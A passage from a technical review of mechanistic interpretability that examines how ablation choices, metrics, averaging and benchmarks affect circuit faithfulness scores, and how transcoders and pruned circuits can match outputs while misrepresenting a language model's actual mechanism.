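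Features have this problem too. According to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), unusual activations are common in both SAE reconstructions and patching experiments. A feature circuit without error nodes can therefore produce unusual activations in the model even before anyone ablates a feature.

### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed how much such details can matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then took the 26-head circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, and changed the test while leaving the circuit as it was:

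| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single sentences instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The edge version with specific token positions matches the original description of the circuit best, but its median score was well above 100%. Prompts that mention the subject first also scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

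The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to compute. Mean and counterfactual ablation remove only what varies between the sentences, so the ablated nodes can still supply the information that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit needs extra nodes to compute it.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change which edges belong in a circuit. They used a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Counterfactual ablation preserves that information, so the edge doesn't belong in the circuit, but it does under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Two researchers using different ablations could therefore report different sizes for the smallest correct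 circuit, and both be right about the task they had set.

Later work suggests that small circuits are especially sensitive to the type of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. When the researchers switched to mean ablation on a task about completing Python documentation, the circuits' accuracy dropped to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but was still 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the graph. Sensitivity seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, which is close to 100% for small circuits.

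A high score under zero ablation also doesn't always mean that a circuit is important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt models to languages with little training data, kept only attention heads with importance scores near zero and zeroed all the others. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, keeping these heads preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping the supposed circuit. But removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removed some interference.

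These results make it risky to compare a feature circuit from one paper with a neuron circuit from another. They are less of a problem for Marks and colleagues and for Arora and colleagues, who each used the same ablation for every curve in a comparison. This keeps the task the same, but it doesn't remove biases such as zero ablation's bias towards features.

### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

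Most experiments on verb agreement measure the logit difference between the right and wrong verb. This ignores every other word. Here is an invented model with a vocabulary of three words, together with a circuit:

| | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Logit of "cat" | Logit difference | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Circuit | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.02 |

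The circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly, so its faithfulness is 1, but it would almost always output "cat" and gives the right word far too low a probability. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the model's output distribution and $q$ is the circuit's, is about 3.9.

KL divergence is the stricter test because the circuit has to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to measure faithfulness, and measures accuracy and the probability of the correct token separately. We expect any kind of circuit to need more nodes under this test, including nodes that have nothing to do with choosing between two verbs. A narrower measure is still reasonable if a researcher only wants to explain the choice between the verbs.

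The answer can also depend on the metric. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, corrected neurons did better on KL divergence and Gemma Scope transcoders did better on replacement scores, so reporting only one of these metrics would make one kind of node look better overall.

### What an average can hide

Faithfulness scores depend on how they are averaged over prompts. Suppose a model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit has 3.0 and 1.5. If we average the logit differences first and then divide the circuit's average by the model's, the circuit recovers $2.25/2.25 = 100\%$. If we divide for each prompt first, the circuit recovers 75% and 300%, for an average of 187.5%. The first method gives a score of 100% even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

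Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread between prompts when they tested the 26 heads of a real circuit, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the model's scores for the two names are nearly equal, because the percentage then has a denominator near zero. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Marks et al. and Arora et al. average the logit differences before dividing, and then average over four sentence structures. Although this method is the same for features and neurons, it may hide different errors in each kind of circuit. A feature that fires on only a few of the sentences gets a low average score, so a small circuit may leave it out and fail on those sentences. A circuit of neurons that respond to more of the sentences might be less accurate on each one but more consistent across them. We can't tell from the published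 averages whether this happens.

The answer may also depend on the test prompts. Both groups tested their circuits on held-out sentences from the same templates as the sentences used to find the circuits. Sentences with new structures would be a harder test, perhaps especially for features from large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became more specific as their dictionaries grew, so a circuit could contain features for the wordings it was built from and lack those for others. If so, large dictionaries would look best when the test prompts closely resemble the original ones.

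### The smallest circuit that a method finds

A faithfulness curve shows the best circuits that a search method found, but smaller circuits may be equally faithful. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beats all 100 of the same-sized random edge sets it is compared with. This shows that the search is much better than chance, but not that it found the smallest possible circuits.

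*Circuit Condensation* directly checks for smaller faithful circuits by testing every possible subset of circuits with few enough edges. On the indirect-object task, this was possible for seven circuits, and five of them contained a smaller circuit that was also faithful. The same check is impossible for a circuit of 200 neurons, which has about $10^{60}$ subsets.

Scoring nodes one at a time can miss the best set. In the indirect-object circuit, backup heads compensate when the main name-copying heads are ablated, so the main heads appear to matter little. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they prevented compensation by holding selected later components at their original values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A ranking based on the first pair of scores would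 add the backups before the main heads.

The search method JuntaLearner scores sets of nodes rather than single nodes. It starts with large sets, learns which nodes tend to be in the sets with the largest effects, and then moves to smaller sets. On all three models studied, this gave better scores than training on one node at a time.

Another approach is to learn a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 for each node that says how much of its activation to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn masks for all circuit sizes in one run. At each training step they pick a random size $k$ and set the mask for node $i$ to

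$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

Here $s_i$ is the node's learned score, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the masks add up to $k$. The model runs with each node set to $\alpha_i$ times its own activation plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its counterfactual value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the right answer. The final scores rank all the nodes, and because training involves many nodes at once, the ranking can reflect how they work together.

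The search method can change the comparison between features and neurons because it doesn't help both equally. RelP closed the remaining gap between them for verb agreement, and a learned mask could change the result again in favor of either one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for comparing search methods under fixed conditions. Its circuit track covers four language models and four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions). Circuits consist of attention heads, whole MLP layers and the connections between them. All tests use counterfactual ablation. The indirect-object task also has a private test set with names and objects that are not in the public data.

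The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarises the curve with two areas. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

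Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit and $f(k)$ is its faithfulness. A circuit that scores 1.3 adds to CPR but worsens CMD as much as a circuit that scores 0.7. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including what makes it worse at the task.

Arora and colleagues added RelP to the benchmark's results for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average CMD scores over five tasks:

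| Ranking method | What it ranks | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Nodes | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | Nodes | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, along a path between activations | Edges | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, along a path between inputs | Edges | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching | Edges | 0.08 |
| RelP | Edges | 0.08 |
| Random order | Edges | 0.74 |

The edge methods look far better, but part of the difference comes from how the benchmark counts circuit size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and only five matter, including the head adds 100 edges to a node circuit, while an edge circuit can include just the five. Mueller and colleagues say that node circuits can't be as sparse under this rule. The table therefore doesn't show that node rankings pick the wrong heads.

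RelP and plain attribution patching both score 0.08 on this benchmark, although RelP clearly improved circuits of single neurons. A ranking method that makes little difference for heads and whole MLP layers can matter a lot for finer nodes, so we can't use the benchmark's results to choose a method for comparing features with neurons.

The choice of ablation affects the search as well as the test. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when it ranked edges using counterfactual values, which matched the ablation in the test, and 0.29 when it used mean values.

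Exact patching, which measures every edge's effect exactly, doesn't guarantee the best circuit either. It had the best CMD on that task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of this. They also note that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

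### Opposite verdicts from CPR and CMD

CPR and CMD are both areas that depend mostly on very large circuits. Circuits with more than 50% of the edges cover half of the range from 0 to 1, while those with less than 1% cover only a hundredth of it. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its curve has to rise from about 0 to 1 between the two largest circuit sizes. This also explains its CMD of 0.74.

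The circuits in the debate about features and neurons are much smaller than those the benchmark tests. A circuit of 200 neurons is 0.04% of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons at one token, while the benchmark's smallest size, 0.1%, would be about 459 neurons. Two methods could therefore differ greatly below 200 nodes without changing either of the benchmark's area scores.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a case where the summary reverses the result. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one curve is high from the smallest circuits onwards. The other stays at zero until about 1% of the nodes and then rises above 1. They compared CPR and CMD with their own circuit recognition score, which averages over the logarithm of circuit size and counts anything above 1 as 1:

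| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Anyone looking for a small circuit would want the early curve, but CPR and CMD both prefer the late one.

The benchmark's leaderboard has changed several times. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built around the benchmark. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that combined several attribution methods with learned edge masks and had the best CPR and CMD at the time. In 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* took first place with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

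A circuit that copied the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of only about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. Training masks to make the logit difference as large as possible naturally produces this exaggeration. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released Matryoshka attribution circuits of heads and MLP layers with their own JuntaLearner circuits on 12 combinations of model and task. The sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. By this measure, Matryoshka attribution, the leaderboard's winning method, does worse than a random order. However, its faithfulness rises earlier on average, which gives it the higher circuit recognition score for faithfulness.

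*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. If components are ranked by the size of their effect, these opposing components enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

Using the sign of each node's effect, and not just its size, changes the results. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by signed effect, with the most helpful first, the average circuit recognition score for faithfulness was 0.59, compared with 0.50 when they ranked them by size alone. Both rankings used the same nodes and estimated effects. Marks and colleagues ranked features and neurons by size, so switching to signed effects might shrink either kind of circuit, and might shrink it more for whichever kind has more nodes that work strongly against the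 behaviour.

### Features and neurons in the benchmark

The benchmark's other track does compare features with neurons, and features do no better. Researchers pick a variable that a model might use, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, and look for the part of an activation vector that holds it. They replace that part with its value on another input and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

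Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, by which they mean any coordinate of an internal vector. For the science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons averaged 85% accuracy for the answer itself and 69% for its position, while SAE features averaged 74% and 55%. On facts about cities, the gap was only a few percentage points.

Those are the same kind of coordinates that produced such large circuits for verb agreement. The results are compatible because this track scores how well the selected units control the variable, regardless of how many there are. A mask that keeps 500 coordinates can therefore score higher than one that keeps five features. The track's results are evidence against the idea that SAE features isolate these variables more accurately, but they don't measure circuit size.

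*Matryoshka attribution* comes closer to the comparison we need because it extends the circuit track in Llama 3.1 8B to MLP neurons and SAE features of MLP outputs, and includes the four verb-agreement tasks. Learned masks gave the highest CPR for every kind of node. The paper also introduces *compactness*, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. On this measure, the masks scored higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of node and slightly lower for others, until the researchers trained them on small circuits more often.

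These results compare search methods for each kind of node. To compare the kinds of node with each other, we would have to convert the benchmark's percentages into node counts. One percent of Llama's MLP neurons at a token is about 4,600 nodes, while one percent of the features in the matching dictionaries is about 10,500. If the neuron and feature curves reached the same faithfulness at 1%, they would give the same area, although the feature circuit would have more than twice as many nodes.

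## Can a small circuit score well and still be wrong about the mechanism?

A small circuit can score well and still be wrong about the mechanism, because it may produce the same output as the model through steps the model never takes. Researchers have found examples in both feature circuits and circuits of a model's own units. Favoring small circuits makes this more likely, because a shortcut often needs fewer nodes than the computation it replaces.

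### The same output by different steps

Two programs can sort a list in different ways and return the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this example to explain why a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output accurately may not compute it the way the MLP does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), arguing that matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can't distinguish mechanisms that behave alike in every test.

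Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely a replacement model and the original agree when someone perturbs both. A faithfulness curve is also measured by perturbing the model, but only by removing everything outside the circuit at once. It shows whether the circuit can produce the output alone, but not whether its nodes do the same jobs when the rest of the model is running.

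Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can misrepresent the mechanism, because it has to match the true output after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained. One of its features can read the residual stream at layer 1 and write directly to the MLP output of layer 10, so the CLT can match that output without using anything the layers in between computed.

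### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A group of researchers tested this on a network whose algorithm they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

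The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e+f$ is 1 when the first XOR is true, $g+h$ is 1 when the second is true, and $i$ is 1 only when both XORs are true. The second layer depends entirely on the first layer's output.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight of its features were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of them were each active on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the right values for both layers. The other four were active on inputs for which one of the XORs is false.

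To see how one feature can do this, take the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. The sum $a - b - c + d$ is 4 on this input and at most 2 on any other, so a feature that reads this sum and has a threshold of 3 fires on this input alone. It can then write $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ to the second's. (These weights are an illustration, not the trained ones.)

On an input like this, the original network has three active neurons and the CLT has one active feature. The CLT's circuit is smaller and has no reconstruction error, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. Yet it shows the inputs producing $i$ directly, when $e$ and $h$ produce it. If we set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before they reach the second layer, the original network always outputs $i = 0$, but the CLT's circuit implies that the output should not change.

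A pair of per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly and got the mechanism right. The second transcoder reads only the second layer's input and has to produce that layer's output, and it learned to read $e$ to $h$.

One reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. On $(1, -1, -0.6, 0.6)$, for example, the original network has $e = 1$ and $h = 0.2$, so $i = 0.2$. The illustrative feature's sum is 3.2, which is above the threshold, so it writes $3.2/4 = 0.8$. The two mechanisms disagree on this input even though they agree on all 16 training inputs.

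The researchers thought comparing outputs was a good test but not a complete one, because two different multiplication algorithms could agree on every pair of numbers. Anyone who wants to edit a model or monitor an intermediate step needs to know which steps the model takes, even if a shortcut always gives the right answer. An unfaithful circuit can therefore matter even when it predicts correctly on new inputs, contrary to what the reader argued.

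Another reader objected that a single layer can compute this function, so the CLT's solution is legitimate. A single layer can compute it, but the CLT was meant to describe this particular network, which uses two steps. The example's small size is a more serious limitation. With 16 possible inputs, a lookup table needs only a few entries. Real text has far too many possible inputs for a lookup table, which may force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps.

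### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but not keeping intermediate steps. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty.

The penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas separate features for those layers would have a combined length of $N$. With nine layers, those lengths are 3 and 9. The tanh in Anthropic's penalty gives the single feature a further advantage, because it caps the penalty on any one feature. A TopK CLT fixes the number of active features instead of penalising them, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

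Shallow shortcuts usually need more features in total than a computation with several steps. This does little to discourage them when the dictionary is large, because the sparsity penalty counts only the features active on an input, rather than the total available.

The researchers proposed summing the lengths of the individual decoder vectors, so that writing to nine layers would carry a penalty of 9. Someone who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because it still caps each feature's penalty however one measures the length. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but also some of the merging that makes CLT graphs small.

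### Signs of skipping in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should have more active features than their late ones. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same data, had a similar number of active features in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from the activations.

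They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the most likely next token. With the CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution came from features in the first two layers.

The pattern is milder in a larger CLT. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, so an even split would be 10 per layer. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the model, where the MLP output is hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 had 13.8 even though early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to cheap decoders, and say that earlier features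 partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. The bias toward early layers is therefore visible here too, but most of the features did not end up at the start. We also can't tell from the number of features per layer whether a particular step is missing.

The clearest example of a possible missing step comes from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders have features for lists of present-tense verbs, which help produce this word. These features also fired on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them against their usual direction changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to these features and connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests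 that the model recites the licence from memory.

The two graphs thus support different conclusions about whether the model uses its general knowledge of grammar here. The steering results favour the per-layer account, because the verb features also affect the original model on other text. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the CLT may just lack a feature that a larger or better-trained one would have.

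Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case. In their per-layer graph for a prompt about Copenhagen, features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the two kinds then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. They say that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there.

These cases affect how we should interpret the shorter paths in CLT graphs. A path may be short because one feature replaces several copies of itself, which is a real simplification, or because the CLT has skipped a step. Both reduce the average path length, so that average can't distinguish between them.

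### A transcoder that memorises

Per-layer transcoders can also invent mechanisms. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

On random inputs, the transcoder found these neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this example and output the whole answer. The original layer has no such unit and processes this example like any other. The three ordinary features for those inputs also stopped firing on the repeated example.

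The reason is again sparsity, since one feature now does what would otherwise take three. Olah found that this feature appears when the repetition and the sparsity penalty are together strong enough. The outputs still match on the repeated example, but they differ when the input changes slightly. Suppose the feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and it writes this value to each of the first three outputs. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, it correctly gives $(1, 1, 1)$. For $(0.9, 1, 1)$, the original gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the feature gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$.

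The layer's Jacobian therefore exposes the invented feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian to test real transcoders. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians to the training loss, the feature disappeared. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly, because in a model with superposition, part of the Jacobian probably reflects interference between features.

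The example shows that a transcoder can do this, but not how often it happens. Language models memorise some text, so a feature that fires on one famous passage may accurately describe the model.

### Perturbing the graph and the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs in two ways. The first was the ablation test mentioned earlier, in which predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

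This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that influence one another, but the test ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic. If researchers freeze the attention patterns, a direct link in the graph will almost certainly appear in the experiment, because both reflect how strongly one feature's decoder vectors activate the other's encoder. Each ablation also fixed the MLP outputs over three layers, which can overwrite indirect effects within that range.

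The second test is more demanding because it compares whole internal states. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then measured how each model's activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so these numbers are consistent with shifts of about equal size that point roughly 37 degrees apart.

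The differences grew in later layers. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model recalculates them. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers ahead but much less well many layers ahead.

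Dictionaries with more features reconstruct activations better, but here they were no more faithful to the mechanism. The largest dictionaries were slightly worse in both direction and size. So a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of the steps.

Per-layer transcoders had broadly the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest transcoders. If CLTs constantly skipped steps, we would expect them to do clearly worse on this test, and they don't. However, the results are averages over many perturbations, so they could hide serious failures on particular prompts.

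### Circuits in weight-sparse models

A neuron circuit can't contain invented units, because every neuron in it belongs to the original model. Its neurons can still behave differently once researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The best evidence of this comes from models trained specifically to have small circuits.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that OpenAI researchers trained while forcing more and more weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers used learned masks and mean ablation to search for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense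 model that predicted text equally well. The researchers mainly measure size in edges, and their nodes include neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

This factor compares two models, not two kinds of node in the same model, so it can't show whether features or neurons give smaller circuits in Llama or Gemma. It does show that a model's own units can form very small circuits if training encourages them to. One circuit, which closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another detects its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

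Making weights sparse after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning vision transformers separated their weights into more distinct groups but didn't make the circuits for individual image classes smaller.

The OpenAI researchers also checked that ablating a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. They used one circuit to predict when the model would fail. The model decides how many brackets should close a Python list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a long enough list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that merely happened to produce the right outputs would be unlikely to help them predict a new kind of error.

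### Pruned circuits that misdescribe their model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, describes a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. Four further tests suggested that the circuits, though they looked easy to interpret, often misrepresented the model's mechanism.

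In the original task, the model continues "when rita went to the woods" with "she", or with "he" after a male name. The researcher made the task meaningless by changing the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The difference in size is some reassurance, but a search for circuits shouldn't find a small one for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

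One head in the original model attends strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every word. The head still copies the name because the circuit keeps only units that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, which leaves little else to copy. The circuit therefore gets the right answer without the step the model uses to find the name.

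A node can play a different role in a circuit than in the complete model. One node was negative on female names in a circuit but positive on male names in the complete model. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the complete model. A reader who interpreted these nodes from their behaviour in the circuit would be wrong about what they do in the complete model.

A circuit can score well on the sentences used for pruning and still behave differently from the complete model on similar ones. The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so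 it must mostly have matched the first name. The researcher repeated the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, so they had chosen the opposite gender to the second name.

These results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, because the replication used much smaller models, different tasks and zero ablation. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but the researcher later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A circuit can therefore be smaller because the test is easier for a false mechanism to pass.

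### How pruning can find a false circuit

Part of the problem is that the search rewarded correct answers on the task, not agreement with the model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* warns that in image classifiers, too, a circuit trained on the labels can follow rules that the model doesn't use. The faithfulness formula compares a circuit's score with the model's, so it would have exposed the nonsense circuit. It would have missed the wrong pronoun rule, because both rules give the same answers on the sentences used for pruning.

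Normalisation can also make a circuit score better than it should. Suppose the model's final vector has a length of 30, with a component of 3 in the direction of the right answer. A pruned circuit might produce a vector of length 3, with a component of 0.3 in that direction. The last normalisation step scales both vectors to the same length, so the circuit's output favours the answer as strongly as the model's does, even though the circuit has lost nine tenths of the original component. When the researcher fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. They then generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this doesn't solve the whole problem.

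A comment on the post describes how a circuit with few nodes can also score well when the ablated nodes are important but their effects cancel. Suppose nodes A, B and C contribute 4, 6 and −6 to a model's score, for a total of 4. A circuit with only A also scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating A and keeping B and C gives a score of 0, so the circuit's complement faithfulness is 0. Both values are ideal, even though the circuit omits B and C, which each have a larger effect than A.

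The commenter suspected that a similar problem might affect recent work on neuron circuits, but hadn't checked. Arora and colleagues' work is probably less at risk, because they rank neurons by the estimated size of their effects. In the example, such a ranking would add B and C before A. Learned masks, which are among the best tools for finding small circuits, are more at risk because training can search for sets of nodes whose removal happens to leave the score intact.

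### The missing feature for "E"

SAE circuits can fail more simply, by leaving out the most important feature for some inputs. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model saw examples of words paired with their first letters, then a new word, which began with "E" in every prompt. The score was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. The features came from one residual-stream SAE at layer 5.

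Across 5,000 prompts, two features had average attribution scores about ten times higher than any other feature's. A small circuit would naturally contain those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a feature other than these two scored highest.

The missing features weren't near-copies of the main two. The missing feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of them in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. Some may be backups that act when the main features don't. Others may be narrow features, such as one for the word "elephant", that now do part of what a general "starts with E" feature would do.

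The experiment measured attribution without running the two-feature circuit, so we don't know how often the circuit would give the wrong letter. It also covered only one letter and one SAE. Still, it shows that a circuit chosen by average scores can miss the main route on a fifth of the inputs. Adding the missing features would fix this but make the circuit larger. Neuron circuits could have the same problem, since researchers rank neurons by average scores too.

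### Tests that would expose these failures

The most direct test of a feature circuit is to perturb the original model and see whether the circuit predicts the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski make this part of their definition of a good replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that the experiment has to use the original model because the graph comes from the replacement model, so an ablation there will agree with the graph by definition.

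Researchers can find a skipped step by blocking what one layer passes to the next. When a CLT represents several layers with one feature, blocking the signal between those layers should destroy the behaviour if a later layer transforms what an earlier one has computed, as in the XOR network, but should do limited harm if the layers only amplify the same signal.

Detecting cancelling nodes requires a different test. If the nodes outside a circuit don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them we ablate, so an optimiser can search for the most damaging choice. In the example with A, B and C, it would ablate B and leave C running, and the score would fall from 4 to −2. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this idea in training, to split a model's weights into parts that keep working under these ablations. If the optimiser could choose freely for each input,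 it could exploit random noise and break even a correct circuit, so the method makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs.

Researchers should also test circuits on inputs where rival explanations predict different answers, such as the sentences with two names of the same gender. They can find nodes that have changed roles by comparing each node's activations in the circuit with those in the full model. Running the same search on a meaningless task would show how small a circuit the method can find when there is no real mechanism.

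It helps to test these methods first on models whose correct units we know. In *Sparse Transformer*, a transcoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and the same number active at once. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, yet the true neurons' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with their closest matching features.

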